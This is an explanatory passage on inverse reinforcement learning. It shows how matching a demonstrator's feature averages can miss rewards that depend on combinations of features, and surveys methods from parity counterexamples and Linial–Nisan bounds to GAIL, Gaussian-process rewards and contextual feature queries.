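Rare combinations cause a further problem because a sample can miss them. If twenty features are independent and each is present 10% of the time, any given triple occurs once in a thousand steps on average. In a sample of 1,000 independent steps, about 420 of the 1,140 triples never appear. A learner that matched the sample exactly would never produce those triples, even though the demonstrator has nothing against them. Ho and Ermon's warning about matching the full occupancy measure applies here too.

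### When every pair matches and the reward is still wrong

Adding pairs of features doesn't help the learner in the earlier clothing example, where the dresser wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white one if they differ. If 1 stands for a red shirt, a black jacket or black trousers, and 0 for the alternatives, the preferred outfits are exactly those with an odd number of 1s.

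| | Demonstrator | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Outfits worn, equally often | 100, 010, 001, 111 | 000, 110, 101, 011 |
| Average of each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average of each pair's product | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average of the triple product | 1/4 | 0 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |

The same failure is possible with any number of features n. Let the reward be 1 if an odd number of features is present and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator chooses at random among the combinations with an odd number, and the learner among those with an even number. Whatever values any n − 1 features take, one value of the remaining feature makes the total odd and the other makes it even. Any n − 1 features therefore behave like independent fair coin tosses under both policies, and every product of r features, with r below n, has an average of (½)ʳ. With twenty features, the learner matches the averages of all 1,048,574 such products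 and still receives no reward.

Adding the last product, which multiplies all twenty features, would solve the problem in principle. Its average is 0 for the demonstrator and 1/2¹⁹ for the learner, a difference of about two in a million. This difference is smaller than any practical tolerance, but it accounts for the whole loss because the true reward gives the product a weight of about −524,000.

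The constant ½ fits this reward as well as any weighted sum of the smaller products can, with a largest error of ½. The loss of 1 is twice that error, which matches the duality result. However, a demonstrator is unlikely to care whether the number of properties present, out of twenty, is odd.

### How far partial lists go for a conjunction

Partial lists work better when the demonstrator wants all n features together, as with the surgical kits. In *Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion*, Linial and Nisan (1990) study how well the size of a union of n sets can be estimated from the sizes of all intersections of up to k of them. Let set i contain the kits that lack instrument i, so the union contains all the incomplete kits. A learner that matches the demonstrator on every product of up to k instruments also matches how often any group of up to k instruments is missing together. With two instruments,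 the share of kits missing both is 1 − p − q + j. Their theorem therefore limits how far the learner's share of complete kits can be from the demonstrator's.

"Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion" (Linial and Nisan, 1990) compares the unions of two families of n sets when the intersections of up to k sets have the same sizes in both families. When k is below about √n, the unions can still differ in size by a factor of about n/k². When k is above about √n, the ratio between their sizes approaches 1 exponentially fast as k/√n increases.

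Their proof uses linear-programming duality to turn the question into one about fitting polynomials, then uses Chebyshev polynomials to construct a good fit. For a reward of 1 that requires all n features, their bound on the loss works out to

2 / (T_k(c) + 1), where c = (n + 1)/(n − 1).

The Chebyshev polynomials T_k are easy to compute by hand: T₁(c) = c, T₂(c) = 2c² − 1, and each later one is 2c times the previous one minus the one before that. With k = 1 the bound is 1 − 1/n, the same worst case as for matching single features. For kits of ten instruments, the results are:

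| Largest products matched | Number of features | Loss is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Single instruments | 10 | 0.90 |
| Pairs | 55 | 0.67 |
| Triples | 175 | 0.43 |
| Groups of 4 | 385 | 0.25 |
| Groups of 5 | 637 | 0.14 |
| Groups of 6 | 847 | 0.08 |
| Groups of 9 | 1,022 | 0.002 |

The last row uses Linial and Nisan's exact result for k = n − 1, which gives a largest loss of 2/2ⁿ for a conjunction. The odd and even mixtures reach this loss because they differ by exactly that amount in how often all n features are present. When the reward depends on whether the number of features present is odd, the same two mixtures differ by the full reward. With three features, matching all pairs lowers the largest loss for a conjunction from 0.67 to 0.25.

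The √n rule describes how the required order grows, and the table shows that order √10, or about 3, still leaves a substantial loss. Bringing the bound below 0.1 requires an order of about 2√n, which is 6 for ten features, 8 for twenty and 19 for a hundred. The lists are also very long. For twenty features, there are 263,949 products of up to eight features, about a quarter of all possible combinations. For a hundred features, there are about 19 trillion products of up to ten, and the bound still allows a loss of 0.42. The theorem is hardly practical as a design method, but it shows that a conjunction is much closer to the span of a partial list than an odd-number reward is.

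Nisan and Szegedy (1994) study this distance for yes/no functions in general. They ask what degree a polynomial needs to stay close to the function everywhere, where the degree is the number of features in the polynomial's largest product. The necessary degree grows in proportion to √n for a conjunction and is n for the odd-number reward.

They also compare the degree needed for an exact fit with the number of yes/no questions needed, in the worst case, to work out the function's value. The degree is never larger than the number of questions, and the number of questions is at most 16 times the eighth power of the degree, though they suspect that the eighth power is too high. The first inequality means that if the demonstrator could judge any situation by asking at most d questions about its features, products of up to d features are enough. Each possible series of answers is a conjunction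 of at most d features, some of them negated, and multiplying it out gives products of at most d features. For example, if the demonstrator asks only "are police near?" and then "am I driving fast?", pairs are enough even if the list has a hundred features, although the designer still has to find the right pair.

### Growing a tree of questions

Levine and colleagues' 2010 method, which came closest to the demonstrators' averages in their highway test, builds such a series of questions from the demonstrations. The designer supplies a large collection of yes/no component features. The method starts with an empty feature list and alternates between two steps.

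1. It looks for a reward under which the demonstrated actions are optimal, and which is as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features. This is a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared error under linear constraints. The reward may leave the current feature span when the demonstrations require it.
2. It fits a regression tree to that reward. The tree sorts states by yes/no questions about the component features, so that states in the same leaf have similar rewards. Each leaf is a conjunction of the answers that lead to it, and the leaves become the new feature list.

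According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the method looks for a minimal tree whose leaves make the reward consistent with the demonstrated behaviour.

Suppose we apply these steps to the police example and require the demonstrator's choice of speed to be worth at least 1 more than the alternative. With no features on the list, the first step finds the reward closest to a constant. This reward is ½ for "slow, police near" and "fast, no police", and −½ for the other two combinations. A tree that splits on police and then on speed has four leaves, one for each combination. Each leaf becomes a feature, and in the next round a weighted sum of these four features equals the reward exactly.

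This example also shows where a tree can go wrong. Regression trees usually choose each question by how much it immediately reduces the error. If all four combinations count equally, asking only about the police or only about speed doesn't reduce the error, because the average reward is 0 whatever the answer. Asking both does reduce it, but the tree's first choice is arbitrary, and in a long list of components it might start with an irrelevant one.

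The first step, optimisation, has an advantage over the boosted learner that Levine and colleagues tested on the same highway. They explain that boosting trains its classifiers only on the demonstrated path and the learner's current best path, while the optimisation step considers every state. It can therefore account for how a new feature would affect behaviour elsewhere.

### A prior over conjunctions

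A tree puts every state in exactly one leaf, so it can need far more leaves than there are combinations when the reward is a sum of several separate ones. Suppose a parcel earns 1 for each of three matched pairs of items it contains, so the reward is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆. Three product features represent this exactly. A tree needs three leaves to determine whether one pair is complete: first item missing, first present but second missing, and both present. Each leaf must determine this for all three pairs, so the tree needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 leaves.

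Choi and Kim let several conjunctions apply to the same state. Their Bayesian method assigns a prior probability to every possible set of conjunctions and updates these probabilities using the demonstrations. Each component feature can appear in a conjunction, appear negated or be left out, so M components give at most 3ᴹ different conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion for twenty components.

The prior makes short lists more probable without fixing their length. It uses the Indian buffet process, which assigns component features to conjunctions one component at a time. The first component joins a random number of conjunctions, α on average. The m-th component joins each existing conjunction with probability equal to the number of components already in it divided by m, and starts α/m new ones on average. With α = 1 and twenty components, the expected number of conjunctions is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … +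 1/20, or about 3.6. Each component in a conjunction is negated with probability ½, and another part of the prior favours leaving most components out.

To compare this prior with the demonstrations, Choi and Kim assume that the demonstrator is more likely to choose actions with higher long-run value, but sometimes chooses others. Their algorithm then repeatedly changes the current reward at random, by dropping a component, negating one, starting a new conjunction or adjusting a weight. It tends to keep changes that make the demonstrations more probable without making the list much less probable under the prior. Scoring each change requires computing the optimal action values under the new reward, so the search needs a great deal of planning.

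In a version of Objectworld where cells near colour 1 but not colour 2 are worth −2 instead of −1, Choi and Kim's method found four features, while Levine and colleagues' tree produced 21. Choi and Kim attribute their method's better performance mainly to its freedom to use several conjunctions for one state. These are the four features:

| Learned feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Near colour 1 and near colour 2 | 8.61 |
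| Near colour 1, not near colour 2 | −11.53 |
| Near colour 1, not near colour 2, less than nine cells from colour 3 | −7.29 |
| Not less than nine cells from colour 3 | 0.51 |

The first two are the conjunctions in the true reward. The other two involve colour 3, which is irrelevant, and distort the result. In the true reward, a cell near colour 1 alone always gets −2 times the reward for a cell near both colours. In the learned reward, this ratio is (−11.53 − 7.29)/8.61, or −2.2, close to colour 3 and (−11.53 + 0.51)/(8.61 + 0.51), or −1.2, far from it. But anyone reading the table can spot colour 3 and question it, which would be much harder with 21 features.

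Both methods require the designer to list every component that might matter. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) drops this requirement and builds its features from nonlinear functions of the states in the demonstrations.

### Selecting polynomial features

Products are still a natural choice for continuous quantities such as angles and speeds, which are what robots usually measure. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with all the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products. With d variables this makes d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, or 230 for twenty variables. Twenty yes/no features would need only 210, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. A learner that matches the averages of all the candidates also matches the mean and covariance of the demonstrator's states,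 since the covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

They then select a subset of the candidates using the maximum-entropy formula, in which a trajectory's log-probability is a weighted sum of its feature totals plus a constant. They estimate how common each state is from the density of demonstrated states around it, then multiply these estimates along each trajectory, as if the states were independent, to get the trajectory's probability. They test how well each candidate's total predicts the logarithm of that probability and keep the best predictors. They test each candidate separately, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

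Baimukashev and colleagues tried this on three standard control tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a given height. The table gives the average true reward over ten test runs, where higher is better.

| Features used | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Two-link arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
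| Random selection | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Chosen by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| Selected by the method | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

On the cart-and-pole task, the selected features came close to success, but using all the candidates failed, with a score of 115 out of 500. This happened even though the task's four state variables give only 14 candidates. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or accidental correlations may be responsible. On the other two tasks, the full list scored about the same as the selected features, but the selected features reproduced the demonstrator's distribution of states more closely.

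The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of squares from that of products of different variables, so the poor results for state variables alone aren't clear evidence about interactions. For example, a pole that stays upright and one that swings equally far to each side both have an average angle of zero, but the square of the angle is enough to distinguish them.

This kind of selection can also fail in the clerk example. If every demonstrated parcel holds both a vaccine and a cold pack or neither, the features "vaccine", "cold pack" and their product equal one another in every demonstration. Any test that uses only the demonstrations must then give all three the same score. If the method keeps only two of them, it may drop the product and return to the original list.

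### Rewards that depend on a count

Lists of conjunctions work least well when the reward depends on how many features are present, regardless of which ones. In Binaryworld, a block of nine cells is good if exactly four are blue and bad if exactly five are. Wulfmeier and colleagues say that modelling this accurately would take 2⁹ conjunctions, one for each pattern of colours. Patterns with a reward of 0 can be left out, so 252 are enough, 126 with four blue cells and 126 with five.

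A tree needs a separate leaf for each of these 252 patterns. Changing the colour of any one cell in a block with four blue cells leaves three or five, and either changes the reward, so the block's leaf must specify all nine cells. The same is true of blocks with five blue cells. The learner therefore learns nothing about the other 125 good patterns from what it finds out about one.

Adding products up to a certain size doesn't help much either. Suppose good blocks are worth 1 and bad blocks −1. A demonstrator who visits all patterns with an even number of blue cells equally often finds four blue cells in 126 of 256 patterns, and earns 0.49 on average. A learner who visits all patterns with an odd number equally often finds five blue cells in 126 of 256, and earns −0.49. These are the even and odd mixtures again, so they match on all 510 products of up to eight cells, but the learner earns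 0.98 less per step than the demonstrator.

Sherstov extends Linial and Nisan's analysis to any yes/no function of the number of features present. Apart from logarithmic factors, the degree needed for an error of at most ε is √(n log(1/ε)) plus the degree needed for an error of ⅓. With many features, the main difficulty is therefore getting a rough fit, and how hard that is depends on which counts matter. Improving the accuracy after that raises the degree relatively little.

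Features that count blue cells avoid the problem. With ten yes/no features, one for each possible number of blue cells from zero to nine, a weighted sum of features could represent the Binaryworld reward. A designer who knew that only counts of four and five mattered would need just two. A method that builds only conjunctions needs 126 of them to represent the feature "exactly four blue cells".

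## Can a learner discover which combinations matter?

A designer who adds products or conjunctions to the feature list has to supply the candidates. A learner could instead search the demonstrations for combinations whose frequencies the feature averages don't explain.

### Thirty parcels in a row

Suppose the clerk sends 30 parcels, 15 with both items and 15 with neither. The maximum-entropy learner that matches these averages includes each item independently with probability 1/2, so each of its parcels has a 1/2 chance of holding both items or neither. The probability that all 30 would do so is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. After fitting a policy, the learner could compare how often features occur together under the policy and in the demonstrations, and add the product of those features to its list wherever chance can't explain the difference.

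When a pattern has no exceptions, the learner can search many combinations with few demonstrations. Twenty independent features that are each present half the time form 190 pairs. The chance that some pair has both features or neither in each of the 30 parcels is at most 190 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in 5.7 million. The dresser's preference shows up only in all three garments together, so the learner has to check more than pairs. It could check all 1,048,555 combinations of two or more features. The chance that any of them has an odd number of its features present in every parcel, or an even number in every parcel, is still only about one in 500.

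The test is weaker when features are common. If each item is packed independently in 90% of parcels, a parcel has an 82% chance of containing both items in a given pair or neither. The probability of this happening in all 30 parcels is 0.0026, which gives an average of about 0.5 false alarms across 190 pairs. The learner would need 42 parcels to bring that average below 0.05. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* warns that noise in a finite set of demonstrations can produce correlations that the demonstrator's real behaviour doesn't have.

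### When the pattern comes from the environment

A correlation can also be real without reflecting a preference. Suppose the supplier tapes every vaccine to a cold pack. Every clerk then sends both or neither, even a clerk who doesn't care whether they travel together.

Comparing the demonstrations with the matched policy instead of with independence removes some of these false alarms. In the earlier example where empty parcels come in four box sizes, the matched policy already sends both items or neither two thirds of the time. It would do so 30 times in a row with probability (2/3)³⁰, or about one in 190,000, so the pattern is less surprising than under independence. If the learner's model of the environment includes the tape, the matched policy never separates the items either, so the pattern needs no further explanation. If the model omits the tape, the test wrongly suggests a preference.

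Even with a correct model, a learner may not be able to identify the preference. Suppose both items are in stock on half of all days and both are out of stock on the rest. A clerk who values each item separately sends whatever is available, but a clerk with a both-or-neither preference could leave the same record. On a day when only vaccines were in stock, the first clerk would send a vaccine alone and the second would send nothing. If no such day occurs during the demonstrations, no analysis of them can tell the two clerks apart.

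### Gaussian-process rewards

Instead of testing combinations one at a time, a learner can fit a reward that is free to give each combination its own value. The 2011 method of Levine and colleagues does this. For any candidate reward, it uses the soft equations to calculate the probability of each demonstrated action in the state where it occurred. It then looks for a reward that makes the sum of the log-probabilities high:

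log P(demonstrations | reward) = Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)].

Ordinary maximum-entropy fitting uses a linear reward and depends only on the feature averages. If the reward is more flexible, the result also depends on which action the demonstrator chose in each situation. A driver who is slow at all 200 police encounters therefore gives the learner evidence specifically about speeding near police.

Many flexible rewards fit the same demonstrations, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. It treats the reward as a Gaussian process, which means that the rewards of different states are random quantities with a joint normal distribution, and states with similar features have strongly correlated rewards. The similarity of two states is

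k = β exp(−½ Σ λᵢ (difference in feature i)²),

where β sets the overall variance. The method learns a weight λᵢ for each feature. If a feature is irrelevant, its weight can fall to zero, and states that differ only in that feature then get the same reward. The method thus discovers which features matter, and leaves the reward free to depend on them in combination.

This flexibility doesn't supply information about combinations that are absent from the demonstrations. In the earlier Objectworld example, no cell of the training grid is near colour 2 only, and a linear reward gives such cells a value of 2 when the true value is 0. Suppose a Gaussian process has learned the other three rewards exactly, with β = 1 and the same weight λ on both features. Let a = exp(−λ/2) be the similarity of two combinations that differ in one feature. The standard prediction formula then gives

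a·R(both) + a·R(neither) − a²·R(colour 1 only) = a + a²,

with a standard deviation of 1 − a².

| Weight λ on each feature | Similarity a | Predicted reward (true value 0) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.86 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.98 |

With a small λ, the Gaussian process makes nearly the same mistake as the linear learner, with little uncertainty. With a large λ, it predicts a value close to the prior mean of zero, which happens to be right here, and the large standard deviation shows that the prediction is mostly a guess. Levine and colleagues use only the predicted value in new environments. They suggest that a learner could also use the uncertainty to avoid unfamiliar situations or to ask the demonstrator for more examples of them.

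The method can require a lot of computation because it represents the reward through a set of reference points and has to invert their similarity matrix. That work grows with the cube of the number of points, so using all 1,024 cells of a 32 × 32 grid takes about a billion operations at every step of the fit, compared with a million for 100 points. Levine and colleagues therefore use only the states that the demonstrator visited plus some random ones. The fit can also settle on a solution that is only locally best, so they restart it several times from random positions. The method needed so many demonstrations in Binaryworld because its prior gives smooth rewards higher probability.

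### Neural rewards

Wulfmeier and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a neural network g(f, θ), which takes a state's features f and returns a reward. Here θ stands for all the network's weights. They train it with the maximum-entropy gradient

(μ_D − E[μ]) · ∂g/∂θ,

where μ_D lists how often the demonstrator visits each state, and E[μ] lists the learner's expected visits under the current reward. The last factor is the effect of each weight on each state's reward. If g is a weighted sum, this factor is just the list of features, and the formula reduces to the difference in feature expectations.

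A very small network shows what changes. In the police example, let "police" and "fast" each be 1 or 0, and add a hidden unit

h = max(0, police + fast − 1),

which is 1 only when both are present. The gradient for this unit's weight in the final sum is the demonstrator's average of h minus the learner's. Training therefore lowers the weight, just as it does when a designer adds "police and fast" to the feature list. Here nobody has to add it, although the network does have to form a unit that responds to the combination.

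The method is still a kind of feature matching. When the gradient reaches zero, the learner's average for every unit in the last hidden layer equals the demonstrator's. (Wulfmeier and colleagues also penalise large weights, which makes the match slightly inexact.) In effect, the network builds its own feature list during training, and the match covers only the combinations its units represent. A large enough network can represent any reward on yes/no features, but training may not find the right one.

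Neural rewards needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to reach similar performance in Objectworld, and overfit slightly more as the number of irrelevant colours grew. But the time a neural network takes to calculate a reward doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations. Each training step still requires a new planning calculation to work out where the learner would go under the latest reward.

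Wulfmeier and colleagues also removed the hand-made distance features. They gave a five-layer network only the objects in each cell and let it combine information from neighbouring cells. With enough demonstrations, it performed nearly as well as the version with the hand-made features. This suggests that a network can learn both the features and their combinations, at least in small grids where the demonstrations cover the relevant cases. If neither the demonstrator nor the learner visits a state, that state adds nothing to the gradient. The network still assigns it a reward, using weights fitted to other states, but gives no standard deviation that would let the designer see how uncertain that reward is.

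### Matching the whole occupancy measure

A learner can also match behaviour without settling on a reward. Ho and Ermon prove that if inverse reinforcement learning can use any cost function, with no penalty on complicated ones, the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Exact matching is impractical in large environments, so they look for approximate matches.

They then show that different penalties on the cost function amount to different ways of measuring the distance between two occupancy measures. Abbeel and Ng's penalty allows only linear costs with weights of length at most 1. The largest possible difference in expected cost is then the straight-line distance between the two feature expectations, which is zero whenever they match.

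Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) instead trains a neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The discriminator takes a single state–action pair and estimates the probability D that it came from the learner. The learner is trained to minimise log D, which moves it towards behaviour that resembles the demonstrator's. Training alternates between the discriminator and the learner.

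In the clerk's case, suppose the learner starts with the maximum-entropy policy, and the discriminator is as accurate as possible:

| Parcel | Demonstrator | Learner | D | Cost, log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| Vaccine only | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cold pack only | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | −1.10 |

Parcels with a single item now get a higher penalty than full or empty ones, so the learner stops sending them. The feature averages all matched from the start, but the discriminator can still tell the learner's parcels from the demonstrator's because it takes both features of a parcel as input together.

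Once the learner sends full and empty parcels equally often, D is ½ for every parcel and the cost is the same for all of them. The final discriminator therefore doesn't describe what the clerk wants. Osa and colleagues note that GAIL can't fully count as inverse reinforcement learning, because it doesn't recover the reward function. A designer can run the learned policy in a new environment, but has no reward function for planning a new policy there. If the stock changes so that only vaccines are available, the training hasn't determined what the learned policy should do.

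Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They compared it with versions of the Abbeel–Ng and Syed–Schapire methods that used the same policy network and the same amount of practice in the environment. These linear methods nearly matched the demonstrator on the three simplest tasks. On most of the others, GAIL did much better, and it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, both linear methods did worse than choosing actions at random.

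These results show that a flexible cost function can matter a great deal, but they don't isolate the effect of interactions between features. A neural discriminator can also capture nonlinear effects of single variables, such as a penalty for leaning too far in either direction.

GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice in the environment, roughly as much as Ho and Ermon had needed to train the demonstrators themselves from the true costs. On one task, moving a robot arm to a target, simply copying the demonstrator's actions required fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

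### Learning the features and then matching their averages

Recent methods return to matching averages, but use features that a network learns. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) does this without training a learner against a discriminator. The method estimates successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature when a policy is followed after a given action in a given state. Averaging these over starting situations gives the policy's feature expectations. The method uses the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the learner's as reward weights, as Abbeel and Ng's projection method does. It then adjusts the policy slightly toward higher reward and repeats, without solving a complete planning problem each time.

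The guarantee still requires the true reward to lie in the span of the learned features. Jain and colleagues say this can't generally be ensured without privileged information, but they posit that features which distinguish many kinds of behaviour will be rich enough. With a single demonstration per task, and without seeing the demonstrator's actions, their method outperformed its competitors by 16% on average across ten simulated control tasks. They take this as confirmation that the learned features can span the reward, but it shows only that matching those features was enough for these tasks. None of the tests varied how strongly the reward depended on combinations of features.

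The features that worked best were trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. The clerk's case shows why good prediction isn't enough. The features "vaccine" and "cold pack" describe a parcel's contents completely, so a network that combines them nonlinearly could predict everything about the parcel. But the matching step uses only weighted sums of features, and no weighted sum of these two equals their product.

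Adding more nonlinear features helps in small cases. Four randomly chosen nonlinear functions of "vaccine" and "cold pack" will almost always span every reward on the four possible parcels. With twenty yes/no features there are more than a million combinations, so a few hundred learned features can't span every possible reward, though they may span the demonstrator's. Jain and colleagues also tried features trained to make the learner's averages differ as much as possible from the demonstrator's, which would search directly for a missing product of features. These features did well, but not as well as the predictive ones, and they needed extra measures to keep training stable.

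### Learned features in language models

The same assumption appears in work on language models. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model so that the average features of its continuations match those of the reference text. The features are internal activations of a frozen copy of the model, taken at three depths. They explain that a perfect match reproduces the distribution of the text itself if the features are rich enough that equal averages imply equal distributions. They hypothesise that their features come close to meeting this condition.

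They also define the match separately for each context, the text before the continuation. This preserves interactions between the context and a feature of the response. In the kitchen example, it would mean making separate comparisons of how often the robot passes above the stove when the stove is hot and when it is cold. The demonstrator's averages are then 0 for the hot stove and 1 for the cold one, so a matched policy has to avoid the hot stove.

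A model can still get combinations within the response wrong. Suppose that for one prompt, half of the human answers are long and contain code, and the other half are short and don't. A model that writes long answers without code and short answers with code, in equal numbers, would match the averages of "long" and "contains code". Only a feature that depends on the combination of length and code would reveal the difference.

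*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses a discriminator, as GAIL does. A language model's reward for passing a correctness check is multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the output. In the story-writing task, the discriminator takes a compressed description of each story as input. It evaluates all the described properties together, so it can in principle penalise unusual combinations.

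Their measure of similarity to human stories can't show whether this happens. They labelled 200 stories on 15 properties, such as genre, tone and pacing, then compared the model's distribution with the human one for each property separately and averaged the results. Suppose half of the human stories are fast thrillers and half are slow romances. A model that wrote half slow thrillers and half fast romances would have a distance of zero on both genre and pacing. They could use the same labels to compare all 105 pairs of properties, although 200 stories would be too few for pairs with many possible values.

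### Asking people about context

When the demonstrations don't make a preference clear, a designer can ask about it. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues developed a way to ask about interactions without knowing in advance which parts of the situation matter. They assume that context often changes how important a feature is, while the underlying preference stays the same. In the kitchen example, the wish to protect the robot arm from heat is the same whether the stove is hot or cold.

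One method uses a small neural network to compute a "calibrated" version of each feature. The network takes the original feature and the complete state, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features, so it stays linear in them while the features themselves represent the interactions.

To train the networks, the robot asks contextual feature queries. It shows a person two states and asks in which one a particular feature is better respected, or whether they are equal. For "distance from the laptop", a person would choose a state with an empty mug over one in which a full mug is dangerously close. Training adjusts the network to make the person's answers probable, on the assumption that the odds of choosing one state over another grow exponentially with the difference in their calibrated values.

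Three questions are enough for the simplified kitchen example:

| First state | Second state | Stove distance better respected in |
|---|---|---|
| Hot stove, robot above it | Cold stove, robot above it | Second |
| Cold stove, robot above it | Cold stove, robot away from it | Equal |
| Cold stove, robot away from it | Hot stove, robot away from it | Equal |

The calibrated feature can then be 0 when the robot is above a hot stove and 1 in the other three situations. A demonstrator who never passes above a hot stove averages 1 on this feature, and a policy can match that average only if it never passes above one either. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learned the reward weights from further comparisons between states instead of from demonstrations, but they say their approach could be adapted to demonstrations.

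They tested it in simulation on three tasks in which a robot arm carries something over a table:

| Object carried | Features | Context that changes their importance |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Distance from stove and laptop, height above table | Stove heat, weight of block |
| Cup | Distance from stove and laptop, angle of cup | Stove heat, fullness of cup |
| Utensil | Distance from stove and person, whether it points at the person | Stove heat, sharpness of utensil |

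The researchers compared calibrated features with networks that learn a shared representation from 1, 10, 25 or 50 different rewards. Each method first received 100 training queries when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. Each then learned ten new rewards from ordinary preference queries, in which the person says which of two states they prefer overall. The researchers scored each method by the share of new pairs of states that its learned rewards ranked correctly.

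A learner using calibrated features reached the same accuracy with a tenth as many preference queries. With only 5 to 10 queries, its accuracy was up to 15% higher when context affected one feature. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three.

The tenfold reduction in preference queries does not count the initial training. Suppose each method needs 100 training queries, after which one needs 10 preference queries per task and the other needs 100. The totals for one task are 110 and 200, a reduction of a little under half. The reduction grows if the designer reuses the features, and for ten tasks the totals would be 200 and 1,100.

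The simulations also favoured the method. The simulated people answered according to rewards that were weighted sums of calibrated features, the same structure the method assumes. When context affected only one feature, the researchers also assumed that the user could identify that feature, and spent all 100 training queries on it. The other methods had to infer the affected feature from general preferences.

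A study with 12 people tested whether users can answer such questions. Each participant taught the system how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how the stove's heat should affect the utensil's distance from the stove, answering 100 queries for each. They then rated four unlabelled versions of each feature: the original, and versions trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated all three trained versions significantly higher than the original. Ratings improved significantly between 25 and 50 answers, then levelled off.

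Six of the 12 participants shared a similar preference about distance from the person, and the other six described five variations. For the stove, seven shared a similar preference and five had their own. A designer who guessed the interaction and added it to everyone's feature list would therefore have been wrong for many of them. But the sample was small, and participants rated how well the system had captured a relationship they had just taught it. The study didn't measure how much better a robot would behave as a result.

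The method assumes the designer already has features that people understand, such as distance from the stove. People must also be able to judge one feature while ignoring the others. A calibrated feature can depend on any part of the state, so nobody has to list the relevant contexts, but the training questions must include them.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that in their simulations, the learned features sometimes failed to capture that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off or the cup is empty. They attribute this to random sampling, which can miss important regions of a continuous range. A randomly chosen stove temperature is almost never exactly zero, so the robot hardly ever asked about a stove that was off. They didn't see this failure in the user study, where the stove had a few fixed settings. They suggest choosing the questions more actively.
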